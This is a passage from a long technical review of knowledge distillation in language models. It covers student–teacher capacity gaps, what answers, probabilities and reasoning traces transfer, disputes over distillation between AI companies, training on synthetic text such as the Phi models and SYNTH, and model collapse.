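| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Long traces became the better choice somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest student gained almost 14 points from them. The four Llama students switched in the same range. What a student already knows also seems to matter, since a 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general one of the same size.

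After training on long traces, the 3-billion-parameter student wrote about 3,400 tokens per answer, compared with fewer than 600 after training on short ones. In one example from Li, Yue and colleagues, it repeated its thoughts and never stopped. Training on one long trace for every four short ones gave it an average score of 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone. Mixing may not work reliably, since *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which even a small amount of long-trace data made small students much worse.

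A more direct test of whether a student can follow its teacher is to have it finish the teacher's solutions. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of 1,000 correct solutions and had them write the rest. A student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. The same correct text therefore helped larger students more.

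Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, found that the length of training matters as well. Two large teachers answered each problem in a set of 12,000. Some students then trained on familiar answers, those to which they had assigned the highest probability before training, and others on unfamiliar answers, those to which they had assigned the lowest. After one pass through the data, familiar answers worked better at every size from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After five passes, they still worked better for the smaller students. The student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 57.6% on one standard test after training on familiar answers and 44.4% after training on unfamiliar ones. The student with 8 billion parameters now did better with unfamiliar answers on nine of ten tests, though often narrowly. On the same standard test, it scored 93.0%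 with unfamiliar answers and 92.0% with familiar ones.

The students differed in more than size. The one with 7 billion parameters specialised in mathematics, and those with 4 and 8 billion belonged to a newer generation than the rest. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from better earlier training.

Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with geometry. They take a teacher and a student that are both simple linear classifiers, each described by a list of weights. If the student starts at w₀ and the teacher's weights are w\*, then training on the teacher's probabilities brings the student to

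w₀ + P(w\* − w₀)

where P is a projection that keeps only the part of the difference that the training examples reveal. For a low-capacity student, P keeps only the part that also lies within the weights the student can reach. Suppose the student starts at zero and the teacher's weights are (3, 4, 1). If the examples vary only in the first two directions, a student with enough capacity ends at (3, 4, 0), at a distance of 1 from the teacher. A student that can change only its first weight ends at (3, 0, 0), at a distance of about 4.1, and no amount of further data will bring it closer.

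This accounts for data that a small student can't use. In the linear model, though, training never moves a student further from its teacher than it started, so the theorem can't explain why distillation sometimes makes a model worse.

### Doubts about the capacity gap

Such damage is common. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the Qwen experiments of Li, Yue and colleagues and added a measurement missing from the original study, the student's score before distillation. In most cases the students scored higher before distillation than after it. They were modern models already trained on a lot of mathematics, and training on a few thousand more solutions tended to make them worse at what they could already do. Much of the table above therefore compares larger and smaller drops in the students'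 scores.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also object that the original study kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the effect of how a teacher writes, but it removes the stronger teacher's main advantage, which is solving more problems.

For their own test, they chose 15 reasoning tasks on which students had room to improve, with the teachers outscoring them by more than 30 percentage points on average. They used all the correct solutions from every teacher. When the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher on eight of them. When they compared long and short traces, distillation reliably helped on ten tasks, and a capacity gap appeared on only two. Each test had only about 100 questions and most results came from a single run, so the result for any one task could easily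 change.

On the two tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's at every student size. The better teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of its advantage disappeared when Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both groups of students the same problems. It was useful mainly because it could solve more problems, and its solutions were not clearly better to learn from.

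That advantage would be greatest for a superhuman teacher. In all these studies, if the stronger teacher's solutions were too hard for a small student, developers could use a weaker teacher's solutions to many of the same problems. If only the superhuman system can solve a problem, developers would have to get shorter or simpler solutions from that system or train a larger student.

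## Answers, probabilities and reasoning: what the outputs reveal

How hard a teacher's solution is to learn also depends on how much of it the student can see. The same teacher could supply only an answer, the probabilities it gave to the alternatives, or the working that led to the answer. One example is the multiplication 47 × 86, which is far from superhuman but takes most people several steps.

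### The answer alone

The simplest record of a multiplication gives only the question and the answer, such as "47 × 86 = 4,042". A student model could memorise all 8,100 multiplications of two two-digit numbers, but there are 8.1 billion for five-digit numbers, and no corpus will cover more than a small part of those. To answer new questions, the student has to discover a method of multiplying, which the records don't include.

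Multiplying long numbers is in the class TC0, so a network of fixed depth could do it in one pass if it had the right weights, but those weights are hard to find from answers alone. If the student answers 4,032 and one digit is wrong, the loss rises, but nothing in the record shows whether the error came from 7 × 6, a carry or the final addition. The student would probably learn the last digit of each product first, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the middle digits depend on almost every digit of both numbers.

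### The probabilities

Suppose the teacher is slightly unsure when it answers immediately, and assigns a probability of 80% to 4,042 and 10% each to 4,032 and 4,052. A student that receives these probabilities can learn from a single record that only the tens digit is in doubt. If it received sampled answers instead, it would need about 900 of them for the same question to estimate one of the 10% figures to within about one percentage point.

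When a question has one right answer, the teacher's probabilities for that answer become less informative as the teacher improves. If it gives 4,042 a probability of 99.9999%, its probabilities are almost the same as the answer alone. Flattening them, as Hinton and colleagues did, would magnify the tiny differences among the wrong answers, but sampled text would almost never show those differences. Probabilities remain useful where several answers are reasonable, as in chess, where students trained on Stockfish's evaluations became stronger than students trained only on its moves.

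Probabilities also show how sure the teacher is, and a student can fail to learn this without becoming less accurate. Two students might both get 90% of multiplications right, though only one can tell which of its answers are doubtful. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection". Training makes the student match the teacher on whatever outputs the developers record and leaves everything else unconstrained. Wang cites a study in which distilled code models kept their accuracy on ordinary tests, but their performance under adversarial attack fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' did.

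### The working

A short reasoning trace for the same problem has three lines:

47 × 6 = 282

47 × 80 = 3,760

282 + 3,760 = 4,042

A longer trace would also include the products of single digits. For the first line, 7 × 6 is 42, so the teacher writes 2 and carries 4. Then 4 × 6 is 24, and adding the carried 4 makes 28. A small network can now learn each step.

The steps also recur, because there are only 100 products of two digits and every multiplication uses them, however long the numbers. A thousand worked multiplications of five-digit numbers contain 25,000 digit products, so each of the 100 comes up about 250 times on average. The thousand problems themselves cover only about one in eight million of the possible questions. The trace therefore breaks a hard problem, which the student would rarely see twice, into easy steps that it sees many times.

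Each step also contributes separately to the loss, so a forgotten carry raises the loss at the point where it happens. A student that learns to write out the steps can also use them to answer new questions, because each token it writes allows another pass through its layers.

Adding probabilities to a trace would reveal still more. Before the first line, the teacher might give a probability of 70% to splitting 86 into 80 and 6, and 20% to starting with 50 × 86 = 4,300, from which it would subtract 3 × 86 = 258. These probabilities show a second way to begin that a single trace would leave out.

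The hardest step limits what a student can get from a reasoning trace. A student that gets each of four steps right 99% of the time solves the whole problem 96% of the time. If it gets one of those steps right only 30% of the time, that falls to 29%. A superhuman teacher could easily write such a step, since it may need only one line where anyone else would need a page. Training on that line would teach the student what to write for that problem, but not how to work out a similar step in the next one.

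Research cited by Wang also shows that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its decision. For multiplication this would do no harm, because even if the teacher recalled 4,042 at once and added the working afterwards, each line would still follow from the ones before. It does harm when the written steps don't lead to the answer, because the student then learns an explanation that leaves out how the teacher reached it.

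### What the imitators of ChatGPT learned

Many of the first students of commercial language models learned from ordinary chat replies. By 2023, several groups had reported that their students nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. Their main corpus combined about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They took models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters that had already learned from human text and trained them further on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

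About 70 paid raters blindly compared replies to 255 prompts and judged about 70% of the best student model's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But adding more imitation data did little to improve the students' scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics, and some scores fell. Starting from a larger model raised the scores steadily.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contrast to style. In one example, they asked ChatGPT and a student model how one family of learning algorithms improves on an older one. Both gave an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely inaccurate. The student had learned the form of the answer without the content, much like learning that a four-digit number follows "47 × 86 =" without learning which number.

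Student models improved on tasks that their training data covered well. Training on 100,000 general replies did not improve their accuracy on a test of factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, but training only on about 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers to such questions improved it greatly.

The paper concluded that developers couldn't cheaply close the gap to ChatGPT by adding imitation data, and should instead build stronger starting models. For reasoning tasks, training on reasoning traces has since overturned the claim about imitation. The small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained on traces from its reasoning model R1 became much better at mathematics. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that training on teachers' written solutions reliably helped on most of the reasoning tasks where students had room to improve. These students had also learned from far better human-written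 text than the models of 2023, so the traces may not account for all of the improvement.

Other findings have held up. The later successes fit the finding about coverage, since a corpus of worked mathematics is the kind of targeted data that helped in 2023. The starting model still matters too, as Li, Yue and colleagues found when they gave the same traces to student models of different sizes.

The warning about raters matters even more when the teacher is superhuman. The raters missed errors because they lacked either the expertise or the time to check. If the teacher surpasses all human experts, nobody can tell by reading the student's answers whether it has learned the teacher's ability or only the teacher's style. Evaluators need to test the student on tasks with results that people or programs can verify, such as chess games or formal proofs.

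### A teacher with a secret key

Some outputs depend on information the student is never given. A teacher might, for example, be able to read messages encrypted with a public key because it alone holds the matching secret key. Suppose it releases a billion encrypted messages, each with its decryption. A student that could decrypt both these messages and new ones without error would have a superhuman ability.

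The corpus is nearly useless, however, for the same reason as the list of factored numbers. Anyone can produce such pairs, here by encrypting made-up messages with the published key, so if a student could learn to decrypt from them, the cipher would already be insecure. The teacher's probabilities wouldn't help, since it assigns a probability of 1 to each correct letter. But a single trace that included the secret key, which is a few thousand bits long, would be more useful than a billion answers, because a student that could carry out the decryption procedure would be able to read every message from then on.

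In principle, a student with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key from the published one. But even unlimited computing power may not be enough if the student lacks information the teacher has. Suppose the teacher sees 47 × 86, but a smudge covers the 6 in the student's copy. To the student, the problem could be any of ten multiplications, with answers from 3,760 to 4,183. If all ten digits are equally likely, the best the student can do is give each answer a probability of 10%. The teacher gives one answer a probability of 100%, so the KL divergence is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a larger network or a longer corpus can't reduce it.

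The result would be different if the smudge always covered a 6. The student could then learn the missing digit from the answers, because 4,042 divided by 47 is 86. Outputs can therefore pass on a hidden fact that stays the same throughout the corpus, unless working it out takes too much computation, as it does with the cipher. If the fact changes from one question to the next and the question itself contains no sign of it, the outputs can't pass it on.

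### A teacher with an enlarged picture

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, studied this problem in models that answer questions about images. The student received a whole photograph, where the decisive detail might be the lettering on a distant sign. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, received an enlarged crop of that detail. In the typical training example, the detail took up 1.1% of the student's visual tokens and 68% of the teacher's. The crop alone raised the original model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%. The student learned by on-policy distillation.

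To show what such training can achieve, Dai and colleagues split the loss into two parts. Let T be the teacher's probabilities on one example and p the student's. Let M be the average of the teacher's probabilities over all the examples that look the same to the student. Then, averaging over the corpus,

E[KL(T ‖ p)] = E[KL(T ‖ M)] + E[KL(M ‖ p)]

This follows from writing log(T/p) as log(T/M) + log(M/p). The second logarithm is the same for all examples that look alike to the student, so averaging over them replaces T with M.

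The last term is the fitting error, which training can reduce to zero. Dai and colleagues call the term before it the observation residual. The residual doesn't contain p, so learning to answer better can't change it while the student's view stays the same. In the smudged multiplication, the residual is 3.3 bits, and a student that gives each of the ten answers a probability of 10% has no fitting error.

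The average M also determines which habits the student picks up. A teacher that can see the digit never replies that it is illegible, so that reply has almost no probability in M. The student therefore learns to state a number even when it should ask for a clearer copy.

Dai and colleagues found that four published students with 4 billion parameters each answered "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model did. The original model used a zoom tool to enlarge part of the image on every question. The students used it on only 7% to 59% of questions, since their teacher had never needed it.

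Imitation still raised the average score on six tests of fine visual detail, from 70.5% for the original model to between 76.8% and 80.5% for the four students. The students had become better at reading the whole image, but also too ready to answer when they couldn't make out the detail.

Refining the teacher's probabilities did not solve the problem. In a controlled comparison, Dai and colleagues trained one student on the crop teacher's ordinary probabilities and another on a version that exaggerated the effect of seeing the crop. The first student's rate of agreement with false claims rose by 8.6 points, and the second's rose by 12.5. The first student used the zoom tool on 48% of questions and the second on 13%.

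The proposed solution, LEAP, lets the student obtain the teacher's view. It rewards the student for zooming in on the region the teacher's crop came from, and trains it to zoom in for questions it tends to get wrong otherwise. With its original tool, the resulting student zoomed in for 87% of questions. On one test, it scored 69.6% with regions it chose itself and 69.5% when given the correct region. It accepted false claims less often than any of the four published students, but still about 10 points more often than the original model.

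Training with these rewards goes beyond imitation, because the rewards depend on marked regions and correct answers, and the teacher never demonstrated how to search. The solution also works only because the student's image already contained the missing detail. A superhuman system might base its answers on private laboratory measurements that vary from case to case. Its student would learn to give equally confident answers, but it could not recover the measurements by zooming in on the question. The developers would have to include the measurements in the corpus and give the student access to similar ones later.

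### The dispute over distillation between companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. The accusation intensified a dispute about how much ability a model can gain from a rival's text. In his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models, noted that distillation in the original sense isn't possible through commercial interfaces, because they don't provide the information needed to match the teacher model's whole probability distribution. But he also called training on text from other models arguably the most useful everyday method of improving a model.

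Lambert expected the benefits to be uneven. In a field where a developer has little training data of its own, text from the leading model could quickly produce a large improvement. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of example answers used to train Olmo 3. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Still, he did not consider distillation crucial to these companies' abilities. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs makes a student worse.

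*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that people have greatly exaggerated the effect. Its author works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' text. He or she regards such text as a cheap and efficient way to start a model reasoning, but attributes the large gains to the reinforcement learning that follows. The post notes that DeepSeek also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning without first showing it any traces, which was less efficient but worked.

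Lambert largely agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He writes that traces from a stronger model help a student get started in a new field, and that a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning follows. Without the teacher's reasoning, he says, the text would be very hard to train on. He also reports that the strongest models are often not the best teachers, and that developers of open models have had trouble switching to them. This resembles the capacity gap.

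By contrast, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) call distillation's influence on Chinese models "plausibly significant" in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. None of these writers denies that text can transfer ability without probabilities, but they disagree about how much of the finished model's performance depends on that transfer after reinforcement learning.

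OpenAI has some evidence on the value of the reasoning itself. Its November 2026 statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, stresses the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. O'Shei doesn't say by how much. We would expect this from the multiplication example, since a summary such as "multiply by the units and the tens, then add" names the method but leaves the student to work out every line. The students also had a small amount of reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't measure imitation alone. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells access to its models and competes with companies that might learn from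 them.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) also has a stake, because it is an American policy group that wants to protect the country's lead in AI. Its report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. But SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't show how much of the Chinese models' gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineers' own work.

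Separating the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could start with two copies of one model, train only one on the teacher's text, then give both the same reinforcement learning. Comparing the copies before the reinforcement learning would show what imitation had added, and comparing them afterwards would show how much of that advantage remained.

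## Language models trained from scratch on machine-written text

The students trained on answers from ChatGPT, R1 and Claude had all learned from human text first. The closest language equivalent of the chess networks that learned only from an engine is a model that starts from random weights and trains only on machine-written text. This test is imperfect because the teachers learned from human text themselves, usually had human passages in their prompts, and were not superhuman writers or reasoners. These experiments can show whether machine-written text is enough to train a capable model, but not how much of a superhuman teacher's ability a student would learn.

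The simplest example uses TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) notes that networks with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from these stories. A network can therefore learn the basics of a language without training on any human-written text.

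### The Phi models

Microsoft's Phi series tested how far machine-written textbooks could replace web text. The first model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python functions. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained it mostly on human-written code. They used about 6 billion tokens of that code and less than 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5, then trained the model further on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

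Much of the early gain came from selecting better human-written code. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 code samples for how instructive they were, and a small classifier trained on these ratings selected 6 billion of 35 billion tokens. After long training on the unfiltered code, a 350-million-parameter network solved 12.2% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With the filtered code, it solved 17.7% after less than half as many training steps, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%.

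The exercises had a larger effect, raising the full-sized model's HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%, slightly above the 47% of its teacher, GPT-3.5. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the student's lead amounts to about six of them. Like the test, the exercises require the model to complete a function from its description, so some of the gain may come from practice with that format.

The next model, phi-1.5, was trained on a larger share of machine-written text. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, added about 20 billion tokens of machine-written textbooks on everyday knowledge, leaving 6 billion tokens of code as the only human text. They also trained a model of the same design on filtered web pages and code. Phi-1.5 scored 73.4% on a test of common-sense reasoning, and the web model scored 60.4%. Phi-1.5 solved 40.2% of school mathematics problems by writing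 short programs, while the web model solved less than 3%. The two models scored about the same on a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage.

By December 2024, the series had reached phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, could compare it with a much stronger teacher, GPT-4o:

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
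| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

The student led on only two of the 13 tests in the full comparison, the first two in this table. Memorised answers probably don't explain its lead in mathematics, since phi-4 also did very well in competitions held after Abdin and colleagues collected their data.

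Phi-4's training went beyond imitation, however. Unaltered web pages, books and papers made up 25% of its training tokens, code written partly by people 20%, rewritten web pages 15%, and other machine-written text 40%. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people worked much better than machine-written ones. They had a model answer each question several times, dropped the questions on which all the answers agreed or none did, and kept the most common answer. They also tested the machine-written code by running it. Later, they trained phi-4 on pairs of better and worse continuations, some of which they identified by checking against known answers. Its lead over GPT-4o therefore reflects human questions, outside checks and the cancelling of errors across repeated answers, as well as imitation.

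In a less famous experiment from the same report, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with no unaltered web text, repeating each machine-written source more than 20 times. The model scored 12.1 points higher on programming and 4.9 higher on mathematics than phi-3, an earlier model of similar size trained on both web and machine-written text, but 14.8 lower on trivia. When rewritten web pages made up half of the corpus, the trivia deficit shrank to 7.7 points. The newer model also had better machine-written data than phi-3, so not all of its gains came from leaving out web text.

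Abdin and colleagues suggest that machine-written text might be good for learning to reason because a language model produces every token from the ones before it. A person may work out a solution elsewhere and write it up with the answer first, and a model trained on that text then has to predict the answer before it sees the working. Machine-written text requires this less often, but a superhuman system's text would lose this advantage if the system searched for days and published only the result.

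### A corpus grown from Wikipedia

SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, is the nearest thing to a fully synthetic training set for a general language model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how two auxiliary models wrote most of it from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The first, built on a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, wrote questions about each passage. The second received the question, the passage and a related passage from elsewhere in the collection, and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. A stronger language model had supplied the examples they both learned from. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because otherwise models trained on SYNTH would have learned to always answer confidently.

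The students started from random weights and had no reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the corpus, the researchers trained three models of 600 million parameters with the same design and amount of computing, one on SYNTH, one on Wikipedia itself and one on educational documents from the web. The Wikipedia and web models couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers until they had some extra training on conversations and exam questions. Even after that, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than they did on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

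The SYNTH model led in the comparison with Wikipedia even though it learned mostly from rewritten versions of a small part of the same encyclopedia. The teacher models added questions, explanations and reasoning. When the researchers removed only the reasoning traces, the multiple-choice score barely changed and the open-ended score fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, so the traces account for only a little of the lead.

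Qwen3-0.6B, a leading small model of about the same size, was still 4.7 points ahead of the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points ahead on open-ended ones. It had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 158 billion for the SYNTH model. The SYNTH count leaves out the trillions of tokens that the teacher models had learned from, which makes machine-written text look more efficient.

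The students' knowledge depended closely on the articles. The largest student, which has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, declined to answer 20% of questions about subjects in the corpus and 67% of questions about other Wikipedia subjects. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for subjects in the corpus, and 62% for the others. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7% of the questions about the other subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. *It's All Training* calls the limit on knowledge a "hard ceiling". A student could therefore know a superhuman teacher's discoveries only if they appeared in the corpus or followed from something that did.

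### Machine-written text alone or in mixtures

Scaling studies give less support to training on purely machine-written text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, pretrained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a general corpus. Some models learned from ordinary web pages, some from web pages rewritten by a 7-billion-parameter model, some from textbooks written by that model, and others from mixtures of these.

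Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the original web text, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. When the corpus was large, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search over proportions, the best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%.

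These results seem to conflict with those of phi-1.5 and SYNTH because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human text, including its line breaks and stray words of Danish or Turkish. Machine-written text contains few of these, so a model that learns from it predicts them badly, however well it reasons. The Phi and SYNTH researchers mainly measured how often their models answered correctly. A model trained on a superhuman system's outputs could likewise predict human text poorly and still be superhuman at its task.

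Kang and colleagues also varied the size of the teacher. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no better than text from the 8-billion model and sometimes worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), which tested teachers from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, found no further gain above 1 billion. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that a model can improve by training on text rephrased by a model of its own size.

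A superhuman teacher could be more useful than a small one. To rewrite a web page, a teacher needs to understand the page and write clearly, and most of its other abilities don't affect the text. Those abilities would matter if it had to solve new problems instead of rewriting existing pages.

Developers of larger models still mix human-written and machine-written text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for it, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar mixture of natural text, altered web pages and problems that models wrote from scratch.

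### How model collapse happens

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known warning against training on machine-written text. It uses the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when each model in a series learns from the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the models' output becomes much less varied and looks little like the original data.

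Suppose one text in 1,000 deals with a rare disease. A model learns the proportions in its corpus perfectly and writes 1,000 texts, which become the whole corpus of the next model. On average, one of them will deal with the disease, but the chance that none will is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If none of the texts sampled from one model mentions a rare disease, the next model, trained only on those texts, gives the disease a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If one text in the first training set mentions the disease and every later set is the same size, the chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. Common subjects last longer, but chance removes them too, and eventually every text is about the same subject.

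This happens even if the models learn perfectly, because a finite sample almost never has exactly the proportions of its source. Real models add two further errors. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best weights. Each generation then trains on text that contains the errors of all the earlier ones.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse using a 125-million-parameter model that had already learned from human text. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a corpus of the same size, trained the next model on that corpus, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell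 only slightly.

The models searched for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which probably sped up the process by favouring common phrases in every generation. Choosing likely tokens helped the chess imitators in *Transcendence* avoid blunders, but it can also remove rare correct answers. If a superhuman teacher finds a brilliant solution once in 50 attempts, choosing its most common answer will leave that solution out.

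### Keeping the old data and checking the new

Model collapse is easier to prevent if developers keep the original corpus. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained networks of 9 to 125 million parameters from random weights on TinyStories, then had each generation write a new collection of the same size. The loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Making the replacement corpus larger each time slowed the increase in loss but didn't stop it.

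A simple linear model explains the difference. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first, and the total can't exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that prevented collapse were themselves machine-written. They worked because they stayed the same.

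Another remedy is to select what the next model learns from. Suppose 60% of a teacher's proofs are correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted proofs are then correct (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02)), and a student that imitates them perfectly will be correct more often than the teacher. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that such selection can prevent collapse. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, on Gwern Branwen's website, points out that selection adds information. Choosing one text out of 1,024 adds up to 10 bits, even if the person choosing couldn't have written any of them.

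An imperfect checker also adds its own errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows in a linear model that filtering can improve the next generation, but the result depends on the number of samples, the checker's bias and how strictly it selects. Checking errors are a particular problem with a superhuman teacher, because human reviewers might reject correct arguments they can't follow, which would remove much of what made the corpus superhuman. A Lean proof checker, by contrast, can verify a proof that no mathematician understands.

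Whether a student has learned "only" from its teacher also depends on how the teacher's answers are checked. A majority vote uses only the teacher's own answers, while running a program or checking a proof adds outside information about which answers are right.

### Copying once from a teacher that stays the same

When a student model learns from one finished teacher, the student's mistakes don't enter its training data, and the teacher can always write more. If a teacher mentions an important method in one text out of a million, a corpus of 100,000 texts has only about a 10% chance of including it. Ten million texts would include it about ten times. Developers can also ask the teacher for rare subjects directly. Gunasekar and colleagues found that a model asked repeatedly for a coding textbook produces nearly the same one each time, so they varied the topic and the intended reader.

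Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, give a general condition for when models that learn from one another collapse. They call a source stable if it never changes, such as a fixed model or a supply of natural data. A model collapses if any model that feeds into it, directly or through others, has no stable source behind it. A student that learns only from a fixed teacher therefore avoids collapse under this condition. It may still inherit the teacher's errors, but they don't grow with each round of training.

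The evidence from a single round of training on machine-written text is mixed. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in models trained on rewritten pages, but those trained on machine-written textbooks had higher losses, as some theories of collapse predict. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict, and concludes that several of the most prominent collapse scenarios are easy to avoid. A model that predicts human text slightly worse after one round has collapsed by some of these definitions, even though it may be better at mathematics.

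### When learning from a teacher's probabilities pays off

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students from scratch on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, whereas the earlier students in this section learned from finished text. Students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 512 billion tokens. The passages came from human web pages, so the teachers supplied only the predictions. The researchers then tested how well the students predicted new human text, compared with models trained on the human text in the ordinary way.

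For ordinary training, they describe the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text as

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where E is the uncertainty of the text itself and the other letters are constants that they estimated from experiments. As the model and its corpus grow, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E. For a student, the formula has a different limit. An unlimited student with unlimited data would end at its teacher's loss, which is higher than E because no real teacher predicts human text perfectly.

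Ordinary training therefore works better than distillation if the student has enough data or computing power. With less, learning from the teacher's probabilities helps. Larger students need more data or computing power before this advantage disappears. If developers have to train a teacher just to produce one student, they will get a better model by spending all the computing power on the student. Distillation makes sense when the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

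A teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Improving the teacher helped the student up to a point and then made the student worse (the capacity gap again). Students could also surpass weak teachers. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), several students beat their teachers on most tests.

Busbridge and colleagues' student models could do without a teacher because the human text was available and was also the standard of success. No human corpus exists for proofs or chess moves beyond human ability. So with enough data, developers might not need a superhuman teacher's probabilities, but they would still need the teacher to write the text.

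## New ability, or better use of what the student already had

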